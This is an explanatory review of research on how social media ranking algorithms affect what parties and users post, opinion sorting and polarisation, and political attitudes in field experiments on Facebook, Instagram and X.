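Because posts are public, anyone can check the parties' account without relying on Facebook's papers. In Poland the results are mixed. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed party pages for a *Washington Post* report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that positive and negative posts had both done well before 2018, but that negative ones were more likely to get large numbers of shares afterwards, as the parties had said.

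However, the parties' own posts did not match this timing. Civic Platform, then the main opposition party, had become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, three years before Facebook's change. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The party that reported the 80 per cent figure may have been a different one, or may have posted its attacks elsewhere. Batorski noted that Law and Justice kept its campaign against "LGBT ideology" off its main account, and that much of the parties' online fighting happens on pages with no official connection to them.

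Parties in twelve European countries became slightly more negative between the European election campaigns of 2014 and 2019. Attacks on opponents rose from 5 to 7 per cent of their Facebook posts, and posts that appealed to fear, anger or similar feelings rose from 5 to 8 per cent. These emotional posts already got more engagement than others in 2014, so the incentive to write them predates the 2018 ranking change. But attacks on opponents brought significantly more shares and comments only in 2019. Because the comparison covers just two campaigns, five years apart, the ranking change is one of several possible explanations, along with the growth of populist parties and the introduction of the angry emoji.

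Even longer records are hard to interpret. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but the count began in autumn 2017, during the clashes over Catalan independence and before Facebook changed its ranking. In March 2019, the tracking firm NewsWhip published data showing that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns were doing well on Facebook, but Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, pointed out that they might have risen even without the algorithm.

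The largest count suggests that supply changed differently. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They compared what those pages and groups published with a forecast, based on earlier trends, of what they would have published without the 2018 change. In the first year, the share of posts about politics was 15.5 per cent higher than forecast, but the number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast. The increase in share is relative, so a share of 18 per cent, the average from 2012 to 2023, would become about 21 per cent.

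Both results can hold only if other posts became scarcer. Since politics started at 18 per cent, non-political posts would have had to fall by about a sixth. Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook filtered these posts out of people's feeds. But their data record what pages published, whether or not it appeared in a feed, so a simpler reading is that many non-political pages posted less. Their owners had reason to post less if their posts no longer reached anyone. Topix, a news site known for its local forums, lost 53 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and its former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

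If that reading is right, the supply of posts became more political because other publishers gave up posting, which could happen without any political page changing its behaviour. The study measures whether posts were about politics, not whether they were hostile, so it cannot confirm what the Polish and Spanish parties said. Zaman and colleagues also warn that elections, the pandemic and other changes at Facebook overlap with the periods they compare.

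Publishers changed their output much less when Facebook moved in the other direction. After the company began to reduce political content in feeds in February 2021, the pages and groups in the same study published only about half a per cent fewer political posts than forecast, and the political share did not change significantly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news also lost visibility over the following years. Publishing clearly followed reach less closely here than in the 46 per cent example. A newspaper writes its articles for its own site anyway, and posting a link on Facebook takes almost no effort, even if few people see it.

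### How posters learn what works

Political parties employ people to study engagement figures. Ordinary users may learn from the same figures without trying to, because getting a hundred likes on a post feels better than getting two.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), the psychologist William Brady and colleagues tested whether people learn outrage this way. They used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who had received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. A dramatic news story could have increased both the outrage and the likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments with a total of 240 people on a mock social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants whose outrage received more likes learned to express more of it. On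 Twitter, people in ideologically extreme networks were less sensitive to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already normal there and needed no encouragement.

This is good evidence that people respond to one another's approval. Ranking affects this feedback by determining how many people see a post and can like it. Brady and colleagues did not vary the ranking, so its contribution has to be inferred. The same feedback would exist in a chronological feed, though it would probably reward different posts. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that companies encourage people to overestimate the algorithm's influence because they promote that influence to advertisers.

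In the experiment mentioned earlier, only some of the users who received extra engagement posted more, but they may be enough to change the supply of posts if they are the people who post most. The kind of feedback also matters. Facebook's researchers found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Someone whose holiday photo attracts angry reactions may post less, even though the formula counted each one as several likes. A political party's social media manager may welcome such reactions because they increase reach.

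Facebook acted as though ranking weights influence what people post. According to Merrill and Oremus, it gave very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. To encourage live video, it set weights as high as 600. People did broadcast live, and according to an internal document, the weight contributed to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the live video weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. A high weight on comments should likewise be expected to produce more arguments.

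### Competing for a place in the feed

The Spanish parties said they would rather not attack but did it anyway. This makes sense if they compete for limited space. Suppose two parties share 200 views, and a hostile post gets 1.5 times the views of a calm one. If both are calm, each gets 100. If only one turns hostile, it gets 120 and its rival gets 80. If both turn hostile, each gets 100 again.

Suppose hostility also loses a party goodwill worth ten views. Attacking is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because it brings 110 instead of 100 against a calm rival and 90 instead of 80 against a hostile one. So both attack and end up with 90, when they could have had 100. In this example, a party could sincerely complain about the incentive and still do worse by ignoring it alone. Neither party would attack if the lost goodwill were worth more than the 20 views that attacking gains.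 A platform could therefore change the parties' behaviour by reducing that gain below the value of the lost goodwill, without removing it entirely.

Some creators leave because they cannot adapt. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, gives an example with eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second, and a creator who gets fewer than four users in a period quits. If the recommender sends every user to their favourite, the second creator gets only three users and quits, which leaves all eight users with only the first.

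But one of the first creator's five fans likes both creators almost equally. If the recommender sends that person to the second creator, each creator has four users and both stay. Suppose users get 10 points from their favourite creator, the nearly indifferent user gets 9 from the second creator, and the second creator's three fans get 4 each from the first if their favourite leaves. Giving everyone their favourite produces 80 points in the first period but only 62 in each later one, for a total of 638 over ten periods. Sending the nearly indifferent user to the second creator produces 79 points in every period, for a total of 790.

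So a recommender can reduce the choice available to its users by serving each of them as well as possible at every moment. An A/B test of the kind described earlier would favour the wrong policy if it ended after one period. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge that the example is unrealistic. In it, creators can't change what they make or move to another platform, and the recommender knows exactly what everyone wants.

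Creators know far less about the audience than the platform does, because each deals with only a small fraction of its users. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) suggests that this limits their ability to make what people would value. For example, a creator might not know that 50,000 people want calm explanations of pension policy, but can still see that an insulting post did well yesterday. The paper argues that platforms should plan for the whole system of users and creators, and says that few if any large ones do.

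### Ranking as a selection environment

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs and have paid too little attention to how repeated ranking changes the messages available to everybody. Ranking gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes. He calls this a selection environment. On this view, the information available to the public can get worse even when experiments find little short-term persuasion. An earlier review, *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, set similar priorities. It found no strong support for widespread effects from filter bubbles and focused instead on the incentive to produce divisive material.

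Ranking resembles natural selection in that nobody has to intend the result. The comparison can mislead, though, because publishers can see their engagement figures and deliberately change course, and the platform sets the ranking criteria and can change them overnight.

The early steps of the argument have the best support. Researchers have measured the reward directly, as in the Twitter audit, which found that ranking raised the share of angry political posts. Brady and colleagues measured learning, including in experiments, but the reward they studied was likes rather than rank. The claim that parties learned from Facebook's ranking rests on what the parties told the company.

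The claim that the whole supply shifts as a result is still largely an inference. The Polish figures partly contradict it, the European ones show a small shift with several possible causes, and the American count shows a change in subject matter that may have come from pages that stopped posting. None of them measures the supply of misinformation, which is Clementson's subject. Facebook's papers report how much misinformation users *saw*, which a ranking can change within hours without anyone writing a different post.

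His explanation for the weak results of persuasion experiments is plausible, but those results are not evidence for it, because we would expect the same results if feeds had little effect of any kind. A better test would start from a prediction that could fail. If parties had learned from the ranking to post angrier content, their posts should have slowly become somewhat less angry after September 2020, when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, and more so on Facebook than elsewhere. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, was asked about this a year later. His party had more Facebook followers than any other in the country, and he said he had not noticed much difference.

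## How effects on individuals add up to polarisation and fragmentation

A country can become more divided even if publishers keep posting the same kind of content and nobody's opinion changes much. Division depends on how opinions, friendships and attention are distributed among people, and a feed can rearrange these while changing each person only slightly. It could do this by changing whom people listen to, aligning disputes that used to be separate, giving people a false picture of one another, or changing how much they read in common. The evidence for these four routes and the role of ranking in them both vary considerably.

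### Whom people listen to

People decide whom to follow partly based on what the feed has shown them. Ranking therefore affects the network of follows, which then limits which posts are available to rank.

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024), in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, simulated this process with data from French political Twitter. Their preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, explains the calibration. They used who retweeted whom to place each account on a circle of political positions, where two accounts can be at most 1 apart. From data for autumn 2021, they estimated how often people posted, how negative their posts were, and how quickly the chance of a retweet fell as the distance between reader and author grew. When a simulated user retweets someone, the user's position shifts in proportion to the distance between them. After a simulated month, this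 rule put more than three-quarters of users within 0.05 of their real position. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it may seem, since few people's politics change much in a month.

The researchers compared a chronological feed with three that ranked posts by the predicted chance of a retweet. One ranking used data on the tone of posts, one used data on popularity, and one used both. The ranking based on tone alone showed users 26 per cent more negative posts than the chronological feed but left the political camps unchanged. The two rankings that used popularity made each camp more uniform and moved the camps further apart. In this model, negativity and division have different causes, so a platform could make its feed less negative without reducing division. The popularity data also included how often the user had already retweeted the author, which was by far the most informative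 input, so the division may come mainly from favouring authors the user already retweets.

Twitter's own ranking had already shaped the real network, so the researchers also put 25,000 simulated users on an artificial one and let them change whom they followed. Each user keeps a tally of disagreement with every account they follow. Each day the tally grows by the distance in opinion between the user and each message they read from that account, then shrinks by a tenth. Once it passes 0.5, the user unfollows the account and follows a friend of a friend instead. If the user reads one message a day, the tally for an account 0.05 away levels off at 0.45 and the user never unfollows it, while the tally for an account 0.1 away passes the limit on the eighth day. After two simulated months, the ranked feeds had produced more tightly knit clusters than the chronological one. With the ranked feeds,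 accounts that posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most retweeted 1 per cent as among users in general. They were also overrepresented with the chronological feed, though less so, because the simulated readers were themselves more likely to stop at a negative post.

Most real people probably tolerate more disagreement than this. The researchers had to choose the unfollowing threshold arbitrarily because outsiders cannot see what Twitter showed each user, though they report similar patterns with other values. They conclude that engagement ranking "necessarily" polarises opinion, which is true of their model. But they infer opinions from retweets, so a feed that changes whom people retweet changes the inferred opinions almost by definition.

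*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using people's social networks to reduce opinion clustering. Its ordinary recommender picks creators whose opinions are closest to the user's own. The alternative picks creators closest to the average opinion of the user and everyone within a set number of steps in the network. If a user at 0.8 has ten friends who average 0.3, the one-step version looks for a creator near 0.35. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, the ordinary recommender gathered users into distinct clusters around creators. Averaging over three steps largely broke these up while keeping satisfaction high, whereas averaging over six steps reduced satisfaction much more. Some loss was inevitable because the study defines satisfaction as closeness to the user's own opinion.

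A second simulation used the real friendships of 4,039 Facebook users but invented their opinions. In both simulations, the social network stayed fixed, so people could not drop friends they had come to disagree with. In the French model, people do drop such friends, so a recommender that relied on friends to moderate people's views would have fewer and fewer dissenting friends to draw on.

The evidence for this route as a whole therefore comes from simulations. One step also has experimental support, because turning on the ranked feed in the seven-week test on X changed whom people followed. No experiment has compared two similar societies that built their networks under different rankings.

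### How separate disputes line up

According to both Pariser's filter bubble theory and the echo chamber theory, people polarise because they are isolated from opposing views. Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, argues that contact with people outside one's local circle can polarise a country, even if every conversation brings the two people in it closer together.

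Imagine a country of many small towns, each half left-wing and half right-wing. Neighbours influence one another, so in some towns nearly everyone, left and right, supports a new bypass, while in others nearly everyone opposes it. School uniforms and fox hunting also divide the towns, but each issue divides them differently. Two people from different towns agree on about half of these issues, whether or not they belong to the same party. Now suppose people start talking to members of their own party across the country and copying their views. Eventually the whole left supports the bypass and the whole right opposes it, and the other issues split by party too. National support for the bypass is still 50 per cent, and nobody holds a more extreme view than before, but each party is now united against the other on every one of these issues.

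*Partisan sorting* is the alignment of opinions and identities with party. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg explained why it might breed hostility. He drew on the sociologist Lewis Coser, who held that a stable society has many conflicts but that they cut across each other. For example, two people who vote for different parties may support the same football team, so they are sometimes on the same side. When the conflicts line up, the same people are opponents every time. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares social media to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where boys form rival tribes because they are thrown together.

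Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, rebuilt Törnberg's model with 1,000 people and added a disease. Each person has a fixed party and an opinion on five matters. At each step, one person considers a set of possible partners, some of them neighbours and the rest strangers from anywhere in the network. The share of strangers represents the influence of digital media. The person chooses a partner and copies one opinion on which they differ. Similar partners are more likely to be chosen, according to

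similarity = (number of matching opinions + 2 if they share a party) ÷ 7

chance of choosing a partner ∝ similarity³²

Polarisation is the average agreement within parties minus the average agreement between them, so it is about 0 in the country of separate towns and 1 after the disputes have lined up. It rose with the share of strangers. The person most like you among a dozen neighbours may well belong to the other party, so opinions cross party lines, but the closest match among strangers from the whole country is nearly always in your own party.

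Raising similarity to the power of 32 makes people in Törnberg's model extremely choosy. One extra matching opinion, which raises similarity from 4/7 to 5/7, makes a partner about 1,260 times as likely to be chosen. The result depends on this selectivity, because distant contact speeds up polarisation in the model only once the preference for similar people passes a critical level. Real people are surely less selective, but a ranking model could make up some of the difference by picking the few posts that suit the reader from thousands by strangers. Including strangers' posts also increases distant contact, but a chronological feed of distant accounts would do the same, so the argument applies at least as much to social media in general as to ranking.

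Experiments support the copying step. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) asked several separate groups of Democrats and Republicans about issues on which neither party had a settled position. When participants could see which party's supporters had agreed so far, the parties took opposite sides, but the side each party took varied from group to group.

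Surveys support the link between sorting and hostility. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, which uses American data from 1952 to 2020, estimates that the alignment of attitudes with party can explain 53 to 63 per cent of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, while the alignment of demographic groups with parties explains at most 2.5 per cent. However, the sorting of attitudes has been rising since 1972, so most of its history predates social media. Local life is also not always as mixed as the argument requires. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* cites evidence that Americans increasingly live near people who share their politics, and that even within one city they meet few supporters of the other party.

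The number of contacts people have may matter as well as the distance between them. In a model by Thurner, Hofer and Korbel, which the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna summarises, polarisation jumps once people have more than a critical number of social ties. If real societies behave like this, a small increase in connection could have a large effect in one decade even though a similar increase had almost none in the decade before. Like Törnberg's mechanism, this one has been shown as a whole only in simulation.

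### Mistaking the loudest users for everyone

People's beliefs about each other's opinions can also change while the opinions themselves stay the same. *The evolving study of political polarization* explains that researchers use the term *false polarisation* for an exaggerated impression of the differences between groups. Feeds make this mistake easy because they show posts, and readers have to guess how many people wrote them. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a repeated finding that a tiny, very active minority writes most of the political posts and most users only read.

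Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, measured the mistake in three studies with 1,090 people:

| Behaviour | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts that had posted a severely toxic comment | 41% | 3% |
| Facebook users who had shared false news | 47% | 8.5% |
| Facebook users who had shared ten or more false articles | 37% | under 0.5% |

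The 3 per cent of Reddit accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, toxic or not. Participants in the first study guessed that share almost correctly, at 38 per cent, but they seem to have greatly overestimated how many people were behind it. Someone who reads thirty comments, ten of them from these accounts, could easily conclude that a third of Reddit's users behave this way.

The size of the error depends on the definition of toxic. Lee and colleagues used a strict one, counting a comment only if software estimated that nine people in ten would find it severely toxic. If the threshold is lowered to five in ten, 33 per cent of accounts qualify and the guesses are only 8 percentage points too high. But participants had read the strict definition, and a separate test showed they could identify quite accurately which comments met it.

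In an experiment, Lee and colleagues gave some participants the true figures. Compared with a control group, these participants felt more positive, were slightly less convinced that Americans' morals were declining, and were better at recognising that others also want less harmful content. Their general cynicism and trust in human nature did not change.

Surveys support the misjudgement and an experiment supports some of its consequences, but neither shows how much ranking contributes. People tend to overestimate the size of small groups regardless of ranking. If feeds were causing people to misjudge Reddit, we would expect heavy users to be less accurate, but Lee and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and time spent on Reddit or on social media generally. William Brady and colleagues did find such a link in a 2023 study of outrage on Twitter. They asked people how angry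 they had been when they wrote particular tweets, then asked readers to judge that anger. The readers overestimated it, and those who spent more time following politics on social media overestimated it more.

A chronological feed would already over-represent a loud minority, because they post more often. Ranking can add to this if it favours their angriest posts, as the Twitter audit suggests it does.

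### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Critics say that recommenders leave people with nothing in common, and also that they make everyone consume the same things. Both can be true at once. In the earlier example, a recommender gave four friends the same three books. If it instead gave two of them one set of three and the other two a different set, each friend would still read more widely than before and the group would still read fewer titles, but the two pairs would have no books in common to discuss.

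In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users with known tastes, so they could calculate how much each user got from an item. When a recommender repeatedly learned from choices that its own earlier suggestions had influenced, users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, without a matching gain in satisfaction.

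In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a longer simulation that started from real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders over two simulated years, retrained them every month, and varied how often people took the suggestions, from never to always. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to a few.

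On Amazon, purchases across the whole group became more concentrated as customers took more suggestions, although individual customers' purchases became slightly more varied with several of the recommenders. With one recommender, the group's concentration coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody took suggestions to 0.95 when everyone always did. As the adoption rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 per cent, and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases.

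On Last.fm, by contrast, individual listening became much more varied as people took more suggestions, while variety across the group changed little. A recommender that suggests items similar to those a person has already consumed produced the most variety for both individuals and the group when people relied on it fully. Whether recommenders narrow the group's range therefore depends on their design and the catalogue.

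Each person's consumption became less varied over the two years, which is why Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain in individual variety "illusory". But the decline occurred at every adoption rate, so it is weak evidence against recommendations. The simulated people mostly chose for themselves among popular items and things they had bought before, which would narrow their habits without any recommender. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who took more suggestions still had more varied listening than those who took fewer.

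Neither simulation concerns news or politics, and greater overlap between people is the opposite of fragmentation. To extend these findings from shopping to a public with no topics in common, researchers would have to show that recommenders increase overlap within political or social groups while reducing it between them. The separate lists in D'Ignazi and colleagues' news experiment had some of that effect, but the experiment covered very few choices.

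Luck can largely determine which items everyone converges on. In MusicLab, Lerman's example of how small early differences grow, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) offered 48 songs to 14,341 people. Some saw only the songs. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Even so, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

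MusicLab also came close to isolating the effect of ranking. Its first version showed songs in a grid, in random positions, with their download counts beside them, while its second showed them in a single list with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. This is experimental evidence that a popularity ranking can produce outcomes that people's tastes don't determine. It also means that one run of a recommender is a poor guide to its effects, because the same system might have made a different song, or a different grievance, widely known.

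### What would have happened without ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a very simple platform to test whether familiar problems would still appear. Its 500 users were played by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and given ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties from an American election survey. They could write posts about news headlines, repost others and follow people. After 10,000 simulation steps, about 92 per cent of follows were between people on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, which would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers.

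Larooij and Törnberg say that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms. That is not quite right, because half of each user's ten-post timeline consisted of much-reposted posts by strangers. Their chronological version, which showed strangers' newest posts in that half, is a cleaner test:

| Average of five runs | Much-reposted posts favoured | Newest posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
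| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Without ranking, the political segregation remained and the advantage of partisan users grew. In this simulation, ranking therefore caused much of the inequality but not the segregation, and it slightly limited the partisans' advantage. Showing users more posts from the other side barely helped, because they kept engaging with posts from their own side.

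Larooij and Törnberg attribute the segregation to reposting. People repost content that provokes an emotional reaction, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows along partisan lines. If this explanation is right, the ranking formula is less to blame, but the platform is still partly responsible because the repost button is also part of its decision architecture. The simulated users may be the weakest part of the study. A language model trained on a lot of writing about American partisans may reproduce stereotypes of them. Two other language models gave similar results, but they could easily have the same flaw.

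*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, compares surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, although people in all twelve use Facebook and YouTube. The comparison can show that ranked feeds are not the main cause of these long-term trends, but it cannot show that feeds have had no effect, because most of the period came before they existed. Feeds might also do more damage in two-party systems than in countries where voters choose among many parties.

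*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies linked heavier digital media use to more polarisation, but that the link varied between countries.

Older media and party politics are the main rival explanations. American affective polarisation seems to have grown faster after the mid-1990s, when the cable channels Fox News and MSNBC began broadcasting. Older Americans, who watch more partisan cable news and use social media less, have polarised faster than younger ones. In an earlier version of the cross-country study, the five countries where affective polarisation had fallen all spent more public money per person on public broadcasting than three of the countries where it had risen. With so few countries, that could easily be a coincidence. Party sorting also began long before social media, though Törnberg's mechanism could have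 sped it up by drawing each new dispute into an existing divide.

To say how much of this is due to recommenders, we need some idea of what would happen without them. *To Recommend or Not?* (Serina Chang and Johan Ugander, 2022) compares a recommender that matches items to people with an "organic" process in which people search for themselves. The recommender has accurate information about its items but has to estimate each person's taste, whereas people know their own taste but have to estimate what each item is like.

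Suppose the average taste is 0 and a person's true taste is 0.4. A cautious recommender that is unsure of this taste pulls its estimate halfway towards the average and offers an item at 0.2. If the person searches for themselves and is just as cautious about the items, they pull their estimate of each item halfway towards the average, so they choose an item at 0.8 because it seems to be at 0.4. The same statistical caution makes the recommender's choice milder but the person's own choice more extreme. Which process leads to more extreme choices overall depends on how much the recommender knows about people's tastes and how much people know about the items, so we cannot assume that people were more moderate before software chose for them.

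Chang and Ugander worked with theorems and simulations, and surveys cannot directly provide the missing empirical evidence. Törnberg told Hendrix that the question resembles the old debate about television and violence, because nobody can observe the same society without its media. Researchers have to compare it with something else, and their choice affects the answer. Chavalarias and colleagues found 26 per cent more negativity in a ranked feed than in a chronological one, but the same ranked feed might have looked restrained if they had compared it with partisan cable news.

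## What field experiments show about feeds and political attitudes

Field experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers choose the comparison. They work like A/B tests, but measure political attitudes as well as behaviour on the platform. Their results appear to conflict. Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram did not measurably change people's political attitudes, while a different team found that turning it on for users of X moved some opinions to the right. A third team hid hostile political posts on X, which made people feel slightly warmer towards their political opponents.

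Most of these effects are small fractions of a standard deviation. For scale, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. A lasting effect of 0.1 standard deviations would equal nearly five years of that growth.

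### Turning the ranking off

Meta and outside academics jointly ran the largest trials around the 2020 US presidential election, from 24 September to 23 December. Participants had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds. The lead academics took no money from Meta and controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

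In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a feed with the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a parallel trial ran on Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. They kept the ranking for the treated group but demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. In another Facebook trial, researchers removed all reshared posts. The table shows how each change altered the average feed. Most of its figures appear in Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

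| Share of Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Newest first | Like-minded sources demoted | No reshares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From sources on the user's side | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% | 51.1% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | about 28% | 19.7% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.5% | lower | 1.8% |

The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a ninth less on Instagram. Iyer reports that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds, so some of the treated group replaced one ranked feed with another. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half, according to the science news service Scimex, and left people knowing less about recent events.

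None of these trials found a significant effect on affective polarisation or the other main political attitudes. The strength of that finding depends on how small an effect each trial could have detected. For the chronological feed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for affective polarisation ran from about −0.03 to 0.03 standard deviations, which rules out effects larger than about a year and a half of national growth in affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight measures, a looser limit equal to nearly six years of that growth.

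Politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. For the median user, 6.9 per cent of posts were political, and 55 per cent of those came from the user's own side. Someone who saw 250 posts a day would have seen about 17 political ones, nine of them like-minded. If the demotion removed a third of the like-minded ones, it changed about three political posts a day.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, offered several possible reasons for the null results in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The trials may have been too short, and people had already used these platforms for many years and also got information elsewhere. The trials cannot distinguish between these reasons.

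### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ordinary ranking while the trials were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during the period when the measures may have applied. For part of the chronological-feed trial, the control group therefore had a ranked feed with less untrustworthy news than usual.

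This matters most for the claim that ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed showed 40.9 per cent less material from these sources, or about 59 posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the trial, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78, and the measures would explain nearly half of the gap. They probably explain less, since they seem to have applied for only the second half of the trial. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

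The consequences for attitudes are harder to judge. A calmer control feed would make the two groups' experiences more alike, which could hide an effect of the usual ranking. But the first survey after the election ran from 4 to 18 November, so many participants answered it after about six weeks of mostly ordinary ranking. Outsiders do not know exactly when most of the 63 measures began.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat does not cover a control condition that changed during the experiment. The dispute has since widened to include the project's independence. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two academics on the project, have debated critics, who object in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

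### Turning the ranking on

Participants in the Meta trials had mostly used ranked feeds for years, so those trials could not show what happens when someone starts using one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited 4,965 active American users in summer 2023, without X's cooperation, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

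Before the experiment, 24 per cent of participants (1,206 people) used the chronological feed. The researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. Among the other 3,759, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who kept the ranked one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
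|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects of turning ranking on were all statistically significant except the last, and turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The interval for the combined index ran from 0.04 to 0.21, so the shift could be quite small. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25 per cent called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

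The ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, which fits the direction of the shift. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. Ranking also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent and raised the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. The change in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

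Accounts that people began following while the feed was ranked could explain why turning the ranking off did not reverse the effect. Suppose that activists write 5 of every 100 posts in someone's chronological feed. The ranked feed adds posts from activists whom the person doesn't follow, which raises the figure by ten, to 15. If the person follows some of these activists and the ranking is then turned off, their posts remain in the feed, and the figure falls by only three, to 12. Long-standing users of the ranked feed have already followed such accounts before an experiment begins, so an experiment on them can test only the smaller change.

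Gauthier and colleagues found signs of each step. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, and people who switched away from it did not unfollow them. In the chronological feeds of those newly exposed to ranking, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had stayed chronological.

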